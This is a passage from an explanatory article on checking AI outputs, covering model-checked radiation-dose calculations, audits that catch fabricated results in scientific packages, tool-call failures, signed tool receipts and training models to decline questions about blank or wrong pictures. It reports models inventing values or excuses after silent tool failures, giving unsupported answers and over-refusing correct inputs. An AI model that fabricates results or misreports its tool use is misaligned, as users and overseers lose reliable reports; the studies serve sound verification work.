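Half the calculations in that test contained an error, far more than in a hospital. With only the result to check, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 99 per cent of errors and flagged 4 per cent of correct results. At those rates, if 10 in 1,000 calculations were wrong, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 40 false ones. An alarm is a reason to recalculate, not to accept the model's correction. All 16 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's false alarms about results came with a wrong replacement value.

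Nusrat then tested the missing distance correction on 20 treatments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 left the correction out of all 20 of its own calculations. As a checker, it approved all 20 results that lacked the correction and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones. Knowing the right method didn't guarantee a good check. GPT-6 Luna included the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations but approved 16 of 20 worksheets that lacked it. Nusrat chose this error after seeing the main results, so the test doesn't show how often such failures happen. The models also had no code tool, and medical physicists haven't yet reviewed the questions.

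### Fabrications that match their own log

Asking for a log helps only if the log is real. In the November 2026 preprint *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong tested automated checks on small packages of scientific results. Each package contained a program, its inputs, a log of the run, a results file and a short report. All 74 programs had passed tests written by scientists.

Dong made a faulty copy of each package. In 49 copies, the report, results file and log did not all match, for example because two digits were swapped in the report. In the other 25, all three contained the same false number, either 1,000 times too large or 5 per cent off, and only running the program would have produced a different one.

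Software that traced each reported number to its source flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and raised no false alarms on the 74 clean ones. It flagged none of the 25 fabrications, because tracing tests whether the files agree with each other, and in the fabrications they did.

A language model from a different developer than the one that wrote the programs then read each package four times. It flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the result from the code. In one case, it calculated that a measure of the difference between two distributions should be 1, but the report gave 1,000. Of the 23 flags, 21 were sound and two rested on wrong calculations.

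The model also flagged 12 of the 74 packages that were meant to be clean. Eight of those flags were correct, because Dong had accidentally built real defects into the packages, such as a wrong unit label. The other four, about 5 per cent of the 74 packages, were false alarms. Counting all 12 flags as false alarms would put the rate at 16 per cent.

Running the programs again caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages. It missed the other four, whose correct results were almost zero, because the comparison ignored very small absolute differences. With a tolerance of 0.00000001, the comparison would accept 0.000000001 in place of 0.000000000001, although the first number is 1,000 times larger. Comparing relative differences would catch such an error.

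Rerunning did so well partly because every program was correct. If the program for the ball returns 40.8 but the log, results and report all say 82, a second run exposes the fabrication. But if the program itself contains the extra 2, the second run will match the report and won't reveal the error.

Another part of the study suggests that faulty programs are hard to identify. Over eight readings, the same kind of auditor flagged 72.8 per cent of scientific programs that failed their tests, but also 36.0 per cent of those that passed. When the instructions presented the whole research problem instead of the single step the program was meant to solve, it flagged 87.7 per cent of the failing programs and 68.7 per cent of the passing ones. Some of the tests were faulty, so the true error rates are uncertain.

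Rules and models also caught different faults in data tables. A program with fixed rules found 92 of 140 faulty tables and the model found 65. Together they found 112. The model flagged as impossible an average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. But it missed every table with duplicated rows, which a simple program finds at once.

Dong planted the faults in these packages and tables, the files were small, and models rather than people judged the findings. The detection rates may be lower for a real project with thousands of files. The tracing software would have the same blind spot in a project of any size.

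### What builders can do

Developers can require a model to write and run a program, which makes long calculations more dependable. In the tests by Ran and colleagues, plain-text answers exceeded the output limit on three difficult problems, while a problem with 11 parts needed fewer than 40 lines of code. Running a program doesn't ensure that the model uses the right method, as the smoke-plume problem showed.

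The surrounding software also has to wait for the program's result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models never called a tool. In 462 of them, the model wrote its request to use the tool and its final answer in the same response, and the software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool could run. Using the standard function-calling interface can reduce the problem. Qwen2.5-14B called its tools in 93.5 per cent of runs with that interface, compared with 61 per cent with the software used in the failed runs.

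A tool that fails should report the failure plainly, which is an easy change to make. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) gave models tools that always returned unusable data. When the tool reported an error, none of the responses contained an invented value or a made-up excuse. When the tool reported "ok" but returned corrupted, outdated or missing data, as many as 45.3 per cent of responses did. The researchers also examined nine software frameworks for building agents, and none included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool failed.

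Users also need a log that the model can't write to. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software issue a signed receipt for every tool call, with the time, the tool's name and digital fingerprints of the input and output. If the model's answer lists five search results and the receipt records three, the software can flag the difference. A call that never happened has no valid receipt. But a receipt doesn't show whether a calculation was correct, so a program that used the wrong formula to get 81.5 metres would still receive a valid one.

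The simplest safeguard against missing pictures is for the app to check that a file has arrived before it passes on the question. That check won't catch a blank or wrong picture, so the model also has to learn to decline to answer. In 15 training runs with ten open models, Ahmed and colleagues reduced the share of questions that models answered from blank or wrong pictures. The share ranged from 45.0 to 88.2 per cent before training and from 2.9 to 18.1 per cent afterwards.

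The training had to include wrong pictures, because teaching the model only to refuse unanswerable questions about the right picture left the rate at 77.3 per cent. The main drawback was unnecessary refusals. In four runs with the same model, it refused between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent of questions with the right picture. The untrained model refused 38.0 per cent when instructed to decline if in doubt.

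The wording of a request also affects how often a model gives unsupported answers. Telling the untrained model to answer directly doubled the rate, from 44.7 to 89.9 per cent. Developers who require a bare number or label should therefore allow "cannot tell" as an answer.

There is much less evidence that labels on altered pictures work. People shared the Utah sheriff's picture of Kirk's suspected killer despite its Grok watermark, though we can't tell from one case how many others the watermark deterred. A label that only mentions AI also doesn't show which parts of a picture to doubt. Publishing the original next to the altered version would let viewers compare them. General warnings about AI mistakes also had little effect in the trials described earlier.

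### When to hand the task to a qualified person

Someone planning a garden path can check a chatbot's estimate of the gravel needed and accept the risk that it's still wrong. These checks aren't enough for a drug dose, a load-bearing beam or a scan, because an error small enough to pass them can still injure someone. A specialist should also make the decision when the user can't tell which formula applies, when independent checks disagree, or when an unusual condition might matter, such as the ball being thrown from a roof, which an engineer would ask about.

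The specialist needs the original inputs as well as the AI's answer. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine recommends verifying every radiation dose before treatment with a second calculation that uses its own method and data. Nusrat concludes that a model shouldn't be the only check and that a qualified physicist remains responsible. Human review isn't enough by itself either. Nusrat cites records from one hospital where the physicists' review before treatment missed most of the errors it could have found.

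For a photograph, the qualified person may be a radiologist or a forensic video analyst. A video analyst can document how the picture was processed, look for other footage and compare frames. If the camera didn't record enough of a face to identify anyone, the analyst should say so.
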